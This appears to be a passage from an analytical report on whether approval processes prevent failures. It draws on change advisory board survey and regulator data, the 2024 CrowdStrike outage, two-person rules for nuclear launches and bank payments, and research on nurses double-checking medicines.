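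The result for teams that reviewed only high-risk changes is the most relevant to tiered approval. On average, these teams performed neither better nor worse than others. This suggests that tiered approval avoids the delay of sending every change to a CAB, but it doesn't show that reviewing the high-risk changes made them safer.

The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) used a new survey and again found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The report describes data from more than 31,000 professionals, but that is the total over six years. The researchers also tested, and found support for, the explanation that approval could do harm by slowing teams down, so that they release larger batches less often, and large batches fail more.

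If the shop's CAB meets every two weeks, ten approved changes may go live together. If each has a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, there is a 15% chance that at least one of them does. Releasing them separately would carry the same total risk, but after a joint release the engineers must work out which of the ten changes caused the incident. If they roll back the whole release, they also remove nine good changes. A slow approval process can therefore make changes harder to reverse.

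DORA's current guidance still relies on the 2019 report. A search of DORA's 2025 and 2026 work found no newer results on outside approval. The evidence therefore predates AI agents that write and install software. DORA advises teams to have colleagues review each change, backed by automatic tests, and to use the CAB for coordinating teams and making business decisions, such as whether to accept a risk to meet a deadline. It also warns against reviewing all changes equally, and recommends detecting high-risk changes early and examining them more closely.

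### The FCA's million changes

The FCA relied mainly on firms' own records rather than a survey. It asked 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms for 18 measures covering 2019, including the number of changes of each type and the number of incidents they caused. It also sent questionnaires to the firms and their board members, held workshops, and examined complete logs from four more firms. The data cover more than a million changes to live systems.

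| Type of change in 2019 | Number | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes (high risk or high impact) | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Major changes usually need approval from management and a CAB. They were about 7% of all changes but caused 2,600 (19%) of the 13,767 incidents that the FCA counts in its main text. The rates are approximate, since the FCA mentions nearly 20,000 incidents caused by changes in its appendix, perhaps because that figure includes the four extra firms.

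Change advisory boards (CABs) approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) questioned whether CABs work as a check, and suggested that many act more like "flight control", keeping changes from colliding. Its earlier trial of the method, using 2018 data from four firms, also concluded that firms weren't using CABs as effectively as they could.

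A board that approves nearly every change may still be useful. Engineers may prepare a request better if they know a board will read it, and a board can improve a change without rejecting it, as the shop's finance member did. The FCA's numbers do limit how much the rejections alone could have achieved. Fewer than 10 of every 100 major changes submitted were rejected. If 90 went ahead and 3.8% of those caused incidents, between three and four failed. Even if every rejected change would have failed, the boards caught at most about three-quarters of the bad ones. If they rejected changes for missing paperwork, they may have caught hardly any.

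The higher failure rate of major changes doesn't prove much about the effect of CAB review either. Firms send changes to the CAB because they are difficult, and workshop participants said major changes were complex and hard to split up. Without the extra review, 8% might have failed instead of 3.8%, or the rate might have been the same. Comparing them with easier changes that got less review can't show whether the extra review helped.

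A firm could test whether CAB review reduces failures by taking major changes that are easy to roll back, sending a random half to the CAB and the rest only to knowledgeable colleagues, and counting the incidents in each group. It would need about 1,200 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the CAB halves a 3.8% failure rate. The FCA's firms made nearly 3,000 major changes each in 2019 on average, so a typical one could finish in about a year if most of its changes were easy to roll back. The experiment would provide little evidence about irreversible changes, which few firms would be willing to assign at random.

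In the FCA's records, as in DORA's surveys, firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had fewer and less severe incidents. But firms that made more use of DevOps methods, which combine the teams that write software with those that run it, had slightly more failed changes. The FCA drew no conclusion from this because there were too few firms. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year also had fewer incidents, which is a reason not to treat all formal process as waste.

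### Good change management and better availability

*The New Change Management*, from the research company Forrester, reports that effective change management is strongly correlated with availability, the share of time that a service is working. It ranks this among the strongest correlations in the analyst's research. But sending every change to a change advisory board (CAB) had no correlation with availability, business results or the change failure rate. Companies that had streamlined their process were much more likely to report better business performance.

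These findings fit together if the useful parts of change management are recording changes, coordinating them and checking the risky ones. At the shop, the schedule kept the launch of the new checkout away from the sale, and engineers can use the record to see what changed if payments fail next month. Neither requires a committee to approve every change. Forrester adds that DORA compared centralized with decentralized approval and did not examine whether a change process should exist. That is mostly fair, though *Accelerate* did include teams without any approval process. Such teams can still test their changes and keep records of them.

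Forrester gives no sample size or questions for these results, and the word "effective" makes the main one hard to interpret. If people rated their own process, those whose services rarely failed would tend to rate it highly, whatever it contained. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) has a similar problem. It found that companies with the most developed DevOps practices were nearly three times as likely to have highly effective change management, and attributes this to less rigid approval and to automation, which Puppet and CircleCI both sell.

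### What survey correlations cannot show

Even an accurate survey could miss a real benefit of CABs. Suppose changes at fragile companies fail 10% of the time without a CAB and 5% with one, while changes at sturdy companies fail 5% of the time without one. If all the fragile companies set up CABs and no sturdy ones do, both groups report a 5% failure rate. The survey would show no correlation between CABs and failures, even though CABs halved the failure rate at fragile companies. It is plausible that fragile companies set up CABs more often, because organizations often add approvals after a bad outage, which DORA lists as a common mistake.

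The correlation with slow delivery has a similar weakness. A bank may have a CAB because its regulators want evidence that someone authorized each change, and may release software slowly because its systems are forty years old, which removing the CAB would not change. DORA's batch-size explanation makes a causal effect more believable, since delays do cause changes to pile up, but surveys can't show how much of the slowness comes from approval. Respondents also estimate their own failure rates, and few people could reliably remember whether a rate was 1.6% or 3.8%.

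The worst limitation for matching approval to reversibility is the change fail rate itself, which counts a broken page fixed in five minutes and a lost table of customer records as one failure each. A CAB that prevented one disaster per thousand changes, and otherwise did nothing, would barely alter the rate. The FCA did record severity, and found that change caused 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity but only 7.4% of those that customers could notice. It did not report how often rollbacks failed or how many incidents did permanent damage, but workshop participants stressed complete, well-tested rollback plans as a way to limit harm to customers.

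### Changes that nobody submits

A customer's CAB can't review a supplier's change that it never hears about, as many companies found in July 2024 when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed their Windows computers. Most of the FCA's firms did not effectively track changes made by their suppliers, and said that suppliers often don't tell customers about them. In 2019, supplier failures accounted for 18% of all incidents that firms reported to the FCA, and 22% of those came from a change at the supplier. That is roughly forty of the nearly one thousand serious incidents reported that year.

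## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product with a sensor that runs on customers' computers and watches other programs to detect attacks. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a small file of new detection settings, and computers that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The harm was much larger than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. At a congressional hearing that September, Representative Eric Swalwell listed grounded flights, canceled surgeries and disrupted 911 systems, and cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, hearing transcript, 2025).

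### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike updates its sensors by releasing new versions of the sensor software, which contain code, and by sending out much smaller content files, which it calls Rapid Response Content. A content file specifies which patterns of behavior the existing software should look for, so engineers who learn of a new attack can respond without changing any code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) describes how the company handled the two kinds of update differently.

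| | Sensor software | Content files before July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Automated and manual tests, including stress tests | A stress test when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of content, then an automatic validity check of each addition |
| Release | CrowdStrike's own computers first, then early adopters, then all customers | All customers at once |
| Customer control | Customers could choose the newest version, or stay one or two versions behind, for each group of computers | No comparable choice |

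CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 content updates every day. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress that the company had not treated them as code because they were "strictly configuration information", according to The Record. In ITIL's terms, they were standard changes.

### How the file passed every check

A content file works like a set of completed forms. The sensor software contains the blank forms, and CrowdStrike's engineers fill in the fields to describe the behavior they want to detect. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor with a new form for attacks that use named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The form's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

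CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed the missing value. In the tests, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look the value up. CrowdStrike ran a stress test on March 5 and released the first completed form the same day, followed by three more in April. All four also had a wildcard in the 21st field, and they worked.

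At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released two more forms, one requiring a specific value in the 21st field. The automatic check passed that form because the definition allowed 21 fields. The next time Windows notified the sensor of named-pipe activity, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and reached an invalid memory address. Meyers compared this to moving a chess piece to a square that doesn't exist, according to Government Technology's *CrowdStrike congressional hearing seeks lessons learned*.

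An ordinary program that makes this mistake stops and can be restarted, but this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a failure crashes the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) uses crash reports to confirm that CrowdStrike's driver read invalid memory. It does not trace how the file caused the error, so that part of the account comes from CrowdStrike.

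The mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values was in the sensor software, which had gone through the heavier process. Releasing the software in stages couldn't reveal the mismatch, because no content yet depended on the 21st value. Microsoft's certification program also tested the sensor only with the content files that existed at the time. Customers who deliberately kept their software a version or two behind still received the July file, and their computers crashed if they ran version 7.11 or later.

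CrowdStrike said it released the July forms without further testing because of the March stress test, its trust in the automatic check, and the success of the earlier forms. None of these showed that a form could safely use a specific value in the 21st field. The earlier forms looked like the same change, but they did not use the specific value that caused the crash.

A committee would probably have approved the file as well, because it matched the written definition. To find the fault, a reviewer would have had to compare that definition with the sensor's code. Loading the file on one working computer would have been a much better check.

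### Rolling back the file did not repair the computers

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that first connected after that time were unharmed, but the file crashed an average of about 109,000 computers for each minute it was available.

Many of these computers could not use the correction. The sensor starts early when Windows starts, so a computer could restart, read the faulty file from its own disk and crash again. It could recover by itself only if it downloaded the corrected file before the next crash. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to connect the computer by cable before restarting it, because it would get online considerably sooner than over Wi-Fi.

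If restarting failed, someone had to repair the computer by hand. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to start the computer in Safe Mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need its recovery key. CrowdStrike soon offered a more automatic method, described in *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024), but someone still had to insert a USB drive into each computer and enter the recovery key if asked. On July 23, CrowdStrike added the file to its list of known bad files, which could repair some crashing computers remotely if they had a strong network connection.

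If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. Microsoft (2024) assigned over 5,000 support engineers to the outage. They would have needed about 425 hours each to do all the repairs themselves, so most of the work had to fall to customers' own staff. The actual total was lower if some computers recovered after a restart.

CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the previous week's level by July 24, and about 99% of the level before the outage by July 29. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The percentages include computers that never crashed, so the affected ones recovered more slowly than the figures suggest.

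The update was not reversible for CrowdStrike under the conditions for exact restoration in Waghmare and Sufi's preprint. The company could restore its own file, but it needed its customers' help to restore their computers. Customers could undo a crash with some work, but no one could undo missed flights. Some customers with virtual servers could return to a snapshot taken before 04:09, but they would lose anything saved since, as GitLab had.

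### What a staged release would have changed

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of computers, waits, and sends it to a larger group only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If it had started with its own computers, as it did with sensor software, perhaps no customer would have been affected.

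A staged release would have suited this fault unusually well. Heise's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that the crashes began almost immediately, and they affected every kind of customer. A fault that appears on one computer in a million could pass through every stage undetected. Engineers also need to notice when computers in the first group stop sending data, because a computer stuck in a crash loop may send no error report.

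Staged releases were already in use before the outage. Swalwell told the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally, moved code out of the kernel and built a way to restore computers to a working state automatically. CrowdStrike already released its sensor software in stages, but not its content files.

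### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the sensor's code to supply all 21 values and made the sensor check the length of a list before reading from it. It also began testing each new form before release and testing every field with specific values instead of wildcards. These changes make a similar fault less likely to reach customers.

The company now also releases content files in stages, starting with a small trial group, and waits between stages to collect data. Customers can choose where and when to install the files. When Meyers was asked at the hearing what CrowdStrike had changed besides testing and staged release, he called those "the primary change", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

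CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that a sensor can now detect repeated crashes and put its computer into safe mode automatically. July 19 was so expensive because technicians had to visit computers that couldn't recover on their own, and this feature addresses that problem. CrowdStrike gives no test results to show whether it would work after another bad file.

### Choosing a tier by what the change can do

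Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike now treats content updates as code. That puts them in a better tier, but the company still sorts changes by format. The July file was configuration data, neither code nor a driver, as CrowdStrike said, but a program in the kernel read it and it went to every customer at once. CrowdStrike knew both facts before July 19, and together they meant that a bad file could crash millions of computers, regardless of its size or how many earlier files had gone out safely.

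People can make the same mistake whenever they judge a change by its appearance. The blank field that led to the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud and the number of seconds between signals in Pokkunuri's example from Amazon were both settings. To choose a tier for such a change, someone has to find out which programs will read it, what happens if they fail, and who could then repair the damage.

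Almost any setting can crash something, so a tier based on the worst possible effect would put nearly everything under heavy review unless engineers limit that effect. Microsoft recommends that security companies keep only a small part of their software in the kernel, to collect data and block attacks, and read content files in an ordinary program that can fail and restart. With that design, a bad content file might weaken detection for a while, but the computer would keep running, so a light tier would be reasonable.

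Meyers defended running security software in the kernel, where it can see more and is harder for attackers to disable. His argument applies to the parts that watch and block, which Microsoft would leave in the kernel. It is a weaker argument for reading content files there.

### The case for speed

The best argument for the old process is that content files exist to counter new attacks. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) stresses that defenders must act faster than their adversaries, and that the company had protected customers this way for a decade without such an incident. If every file takes three hours to pass through the stages, attackers have three more hours to use a new method against the customers who receive it last.

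If the old process causes one outage every ten years, and each costs the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated, the average cost is $540 million a year. A staged release that prevented nearly all of that loss would be worth the delay unless the extra hours allowed more than about $540 million of additional damage from attacks each year. One outage is very weak evidence of how often outages happen, so the true threshold could be several times higher or lower. Neither Meyers's testimony nor CrowdStrike's two reviews estimate the damage from slower updates. The sensor's built-in AI detection would keep working during the delay, so customers would lose only part of their protection.

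CrowdStrike chose the tier, but its customers bore much of the $5.4 billion in losses. A supplier that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than its customers would, which is a good reason to let customers set their own schedules. They can now send new files to less important machines before critical ones, or lock a group of machines to a particular content version. But a hospital that locks its machines and forgets about them will miss protection against later attacks.

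The July file may not have been urgent. According to the preliminary review, it was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, which could have waited three hours. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, however, describes it as targeting malicious named pipes that the company had newly observed in attacks, and an attack in progress might justify a much faster release. Even then, running the file for ten minutes on CrowdStrike's own computers would probably have revealed the crash.

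## Two-person rules for nuclear weapons, payments and medicines

A change advisory board approves an action and leaves others to carry it out. For a few kinds of action, organizations go further with a two-person rule, under which nobody can proceed until two qualified people take part. The US military applies one to nuclear weapons, banks apply one to large payments, and many hospitals apply one to high-risk medicines. A mistake or crime in any of these settings can do irreversible harm, which is a good reason to put them in the heaviest approval tier. The second person can add a lot of safety or none, depending on what they know and do.

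### How the US Air Force guards nuclear weapons

The Air Force's two-person rule, called the Two-Person Concept, is meant to stop anyone acting alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or certain critical parts, by mistake or on purpose, according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*.

A 2013 US Air Force instruction set five conditions for each member of a two-person team. Both people had to pass a reliability screening program, know the safety and security requirements of the task, complete training in nuclear safety, and be assigned to that particular task. They also had to be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or an unauthorized procedure, so a guard who didn't understand the task would not qualify as the second person.

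The Air Force replaced that instruction in 2020 with a broader one, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program*. Safety rules that the US Air Force issued in December 2024 still require at least two authorized people to be present during any operation involving a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. They must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. The rules also tell commanders to use the minimum number of people needed. Each additional person with access could be a thief or saboteur, so a team of ten isn't safer than a team of two.

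Some areas are "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone. Under the 2013 instruction, a violation occurred when a lone person in such a zone had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, even if that person touched nothing. An older US Air Force edition did not count a momentary breach if nobody could have tampered with anything. By counting opportunities, the Air Force can find a weak spot before anyone exploits it, whereas a bank that counts only thefts learns much later that one clerk can empty an account.

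The 2013 instruction allowed people to break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatened their safety or a weapon's security, and specified that war exercises are not emergencies. IT departments could define emergency changes just as narrowly, so that running late would not qualify.

The best-known use of the rule is the launch of a Minuteman, the nuclear missile that the United States keeps in underground silos. Two officers in an underground launch center, miles from the silos, control a group of ten missiles. Both officers decode the launch order, which arrives as a coded message. They then open a safe with two locks, one for each officer. The safe holds the launch keys and sealed codes that they compare with the message to confirm the order is genuine. They enter the code that unlocks the missiles, insert the keys and turn them at the same moment. According to The President and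 the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

Even then, a missile normally launches only after the officers in a second launch center turn their keys too, so a launch takes four officers in two places. Nobody can call a missile back once it has left its silo.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to the president's decision. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and doesn't need the agreement of any advisers consulted. The officers who receive the order check that it is genuine, but they have neither the information nor the authority to judge whether it is wise. The rule therefore protects against a launch that the president didn't order, but not against a mistaken order from the president.

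### Malice and error

A second person can protect against both malice and honest mistakes, but an arrangement that is strong against malice can be weak against mistakes.

The separated launch keys protect mostly against malice. Suppose one officer in 10,000 would launch a missile without orders. If the Air Force pairs officers at random, both would be willing in only about one pair in 100 million. The true risk is higher, because an officer planning a crime may recruit a friend, or deceive or threaten the officer beside him. The second launch center makes this harder, since the plotters would need accomplices in both places.

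Separated keys do little to prevent errors. If both officers misread the same message in the same way, they will turn their keys together, each reassured that the other agrees. To catch an error, the second person must know what the right action looks like, check for it and be willing to object. An honest but inattentive second person can still deter a thief, who can't be sure of going unnoticed, but won't catch a misplaced decimal point.

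Requiring two people also makes a necessary action less likely to happen. If each officer has a 1% chance of being unable to act, a center that needs both officers fails about 2% of the time. The Air Force can tolerate this because each squadron has five launch centers, and any two are enough. If the centers fail independently, four or more of the five would be out of action less than one time in a million. Ordinary offices often leave out this kind of backup. If a company allows only two people to approve payments and requires both, it can't pay anyone when one of them is ill, and someone will soon share a password to get around the rule.

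### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose that two people each make a given mistake with probability 0.01. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't affect the chance that the other makes it too, both make it with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000. A second check looks attractive because it would cut errors a hundredfold for the cost of one more salary.

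But two people who work together are rarely independent. They have the same training, read the same badly worded form and trust each other. Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants usually allow for this with a method from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, draft 1980, final edition 1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The method has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a second task fails if the first one has failed. Under a two-person rule, the second task is the second person's check.

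| Dependence | Chance that the second person fails, given that the first has | With *N* = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006, or 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015, or 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005, or 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01, or 1 in 100 |

The formulas are equivalent to assuming that the second person repeats the first person's mistake in some fraction of cases and otherwise does as well as someone working alone. With low dependence, the second person repeats the mistake one time in 20 and otherwise fails with probability *N*, which gives 1/20 + (19/20) × *N*. The fraction is one in seven for moderate dependence and one in two for high dependence.

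Even low dependence between the two people makes a joint failure six times as likely as it would be if they were independent. With high dependence, the second person only halves the error rate, which corresponds to the 50% catch rate in this report's earlier review examples.

When two people's errors are highly dependent, making the second person more careful barely reduces joint failures. Suppose each person, working alone, errs 1% of the time, and training cuts the second person's rate to 0.1%. If their errors are independent, joint failures fall from 10 to 1 per 100,000 tasks. If their errors are highly dependent, joint failures fall from 505 to 500.5 per 100,000, a drop of less than 1%. A manager who wants a better second check should spend the money on separating the two people's work.

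Dependence also raises the loss at which a check becomes worthwhile. If a review costs $100 and 1% of actions are wrong, an independent review is worth paying for when a mistake costs more than about $10,100. With a highly dependent reviewer, the threshold is about $20,200. A completely dependent reviewer catches nothing, so the review is never worth paying for.

These figures are imprecise. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their error rates were good enough to compare ways of arranging equipment and procedures, and to make rough comparisons among plants. According to Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (2026), the values of one in twenty, one in seven and one in two in the formulas of THERP, the handbook's method, have no documented technical basis. Swain and Guttmann recommended revising these values when data became available,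 but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate the dependence between steps from experiments. Student operators raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%, and Yang and Park counted how often students who failed one step also failed a later one. For one pair of steps, five of fifteen students failed the first, and one of those five also failed the second. Yang and Park assumed that the second step on its own would fail only once in 1,000 tries, so they put the dependence at about 20%, between the handbook's moderate and high levels. Their estimates for the eight pairs they list range from 20% to 100%.

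Each of these eight estimates is based on at most two joint failures. The same student performed both steps, so the experiment measured how one person's mistakes carry over to the next step, which may differ from how a checker repeats a colleague's mistake. In a preliminary finding, the estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two steps were on different parts of the display, other things being equal. A second person who looks at a different screen may also be less likely to repeat the first one's mistake, though the experiment did not test this.

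Some nuclear analysts also set a minimum for the combined failure rate of a series of human actions, and use it whenever multiplying the individual rates gives a smaller number. They doubt that any crew is as reliable as the smaller number implies. The same doubt should apply to a company that expects a fourth signature on a form to cut its errors another hundredfold.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

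On August 11, 2020, Citibank sent about $900 million of its own money to companies that had lent to Revlon, a cosmetics maker, after three people approved the payment. As agent for the loan, Citibank received Revlon's payments and divided them among the lenders. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank had instructions to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a deal to restructure Revlon's $1.8 billion in loans. Most of the loans were not due for another three years.

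Citibank's payment software, Flexcube, required employees to enter the deal as though Revlon were repaying the loan in full. They then had to divert the principal, the borrowed sum, to an internal account so that only the interest would leave the bank.

To divert the principal, the employee had to set the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields to the internal account. Citibank's manual explained this, but the screen didn't make it obvious. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* reproduces the screen, which shows "PRINCIPAL" directed to an internal account. Anyone who didn't know about the other two fields would have thought the entry was correct.

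Citibank required three people for a payment. One entered it, a second checked it, and a third, more senior, gave final approval.

| Person | What the person saw | What the person missed |
|---|---|---|
| First, who entered the payment | A screen with three fields, one of them named after the very thing to be diverted | FRONT and FUND also needed the internal account |
| Second, who checked it | The first person's completed entry, with the internal account beside PRINCIPAL | The two fields that the first person had left unset |
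| Third, who approved it | A request for approval of an entry that two colleagues thought correct | The same two fields, because he too believed that PRINCIPAL was enough |

The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the employees expected money to leave because the interest was going to the lenders. The same warning would have appeared for a correct payment, so it couldn't help them notice the error. The bank found the error the next day, when it reviewed the previous day's payments.

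If each of the three had an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding the screen, all three would misunderstand it once in a million payments. Under the handbook's formula for high dependence, all three would do so about once in 390. But the same confusing screen misled all three, so the true rate may have been closer to 1 in 100, the figure for complete dependence. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

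The three approvals offered some protection against fraud, since a dishonest employee would have had to fool or recruit two colleagues. They didn't catch the error because the second and third people checked the same thing as the first, whether the internal account was in the right place, on the same screen and with the same mistaken belief. A better check would have been to ask someone who hadn't seen the entry how much money should leave the bank that day, and to compare the answer with the total the software was about to send. The answer would have been $7.8 million and the total was more than a hundred times as large, a difference anyone could have noticed without understanding the three fields.

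The break-even rule easily justifies such a check. If payment errors of this kind could cost $500 million each and the check would catch half of them, paying $100 for the check is worthwhile even if only one payment in a million goes wrong.

### Whether Citibank could get the money back

A bank can send a wire transfer on its own, but it needs the recipient's consent or a court order to get it back. Citibank asked the lenders to return the money it had sent them by mistake. Some did, but ten investment firms kept about $500 million, and the bank sued them.

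In February 2021 a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled that the lenders could keep the money. New York law protects a creditor who is owed the money, doesn't know that the payment is a mistake and did nothing to cause it. The payments matched to the cent what Revlon owed each lender. Furman found it reasonable for the lenders to believe that Revlon had chosen to repay early, because a mistake of that size by such a large bank seemed unlikely.

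An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. It held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked whether the payment was a mistake, and that the defense didn't cover a loan that wasn't yet due. LexBlog likewise notes that courts had historically applied this defense to bank transfers that paid debts already due. Citibank settled with all ten lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

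Recovering the money took more than two years, a trial that Citibank lost, and an appeal. When an employee decides how carefully to check a payment, nobody can know how a court will later rule on it, so a bank should treat a large wire transfer as irreversible, even though it may eventually get the money back.

A delay might have protected Citibank better than a fourth approver. The bank noticed the error within a day, so if it had held the unusually large payment overnight, an employee could have canceled it in the morning. Banks can't hold every payment overnight, because some are urgent and late payments cause problems, but an interest payment more than a hundred times its expected size would have been a good one to hold.

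### Double-checking medicines

Nurses give medicines often enough for researchers to compare what happens with and without a second person. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it, especially if it is a strong painkiller, a cancer drug or an intravenous drug. The checks are meant to be independent, so each nurse should compare the medicine with the patient's chart and work out the dose without hearing the other's answer. In practice, the first nurse often tells the second what to expect, for example by saying "this is five milligrams of morphine, can you check it?" Researchers call this a primed check.

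Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched the literature up to October 2018 and reviewed 13 studies that measured either the effect of double-checking on errors or how often nurses did it. Ten were observational and three were randomized trials, two in hospitals and one with a simulated patient. The reviewers rated only three of the 13 studies as good. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

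The good-quality study with a positive result covered 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital. Nurses double-checked 81% of them, and the odds of an error were 56% lower for those doses. But the checks were not assigned at random. If nurses both skip the second check and make more mistakes when they are rushed, the checked doses will look safer even if checking does nothing.

In the simulated trial, researchers planted two mistakes, a wrong dose and a wrong drug, for 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. With a required double check, 33% of pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% without one. All the double-checking pairs caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. The results favor double-checking, though most pairs that did it still missed the wrong dose.

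If one nurse catches a wrong dose 9% of the time, two independent nurses should catch it about 17% of the time, but the double-checking pairs caught it 33% of the time. They may have been more careful because they were handling insulin, which nurses know to be dangerous, while the other group had a sedative. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since only seven pairs in one group and two in the other caught the wrong dose. In some double-checking pairs, when the first nurse raised a concern, the second wrongly reassured her or hurried her along, so a second person can also remove a doubt that would otherwise have prevented the mistake.

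The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients over 46 weeks. Staff recorded about 2.1 errors per thousand doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one, or one fewer error for roughly every 1,200 doses. The trial relied partly on staff reporting their own mistakes, so it must have missed many. A small time study on a geriatric ward estimated that using a single nurse would save 17 hours per thousand doses. By these figures, the second nurse spent about 20 hours for each recorded error prevented. That time may be well spent if the error would have killed a patient, but not if it would have delayed a vitamin tablet by half an hour.

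Some of the same researchers then studied a children's hospital in Sydney, where trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, with written instructions and a flow chart. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

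| Doses for which policy required an independent double check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| One nurse primed the other | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Nurses made an incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nearly every dose had two signatures, but the nurses followed every step of the policy for only one dose in a hundred, so an audit of signatures alone would have missed almost all the violations.

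The primed checks seem to have achieved little. The observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, most of which would do little harm. After adjusting for differences among patients, nurses and working conditions, they found no significant link between double-checking and either the number of errors or their potential severity. The estimate is imprecise because only 231 doses lacked a full check. Double-checking could have cut the odds of an error by about a third or raised them by about a fifth, but a large benefit is unlikely.

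The required checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day, or roughly A$2.7 million a year. This excludes the time the first nurse spent looking for a second.

The policy let nurses decide whether to double-check another 1,577 doses of medicines such as creams and vitamins, and they did so for about a quarter. The observers found 29 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 37 without, a significant difference after the same adjustments. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a second check. They may have asked when they were unsure, which would direct the second nurse's attention to the doses that needed it. But nurses who were doing two things at once were less likely to ask, so the lower error rate may also be because people make fewer mistakes when they have time.

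The Sydney study can't show whether independent double-checking works, because the nurses almost never did it. But hospitals that require double-checking mostly get primed checks, so the study's results are the best guide to the rule's effect in practice.

### Why the second check becomes a formality

The nurses in these studies don't appear lazy or badly informed. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's wards, describes primed checking as a way to meet the two-signature requirement when there isn't enough staff or time for a real check. One nurse who had given the same dose for three shifts saw no need to repeat the whole process, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably right nearly every time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a newer systematic review,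 lists the main obstacles as frequent interruptions, lack of a second nurse, heavy workloads, crowded wards and a belief that the check isn't necessary.

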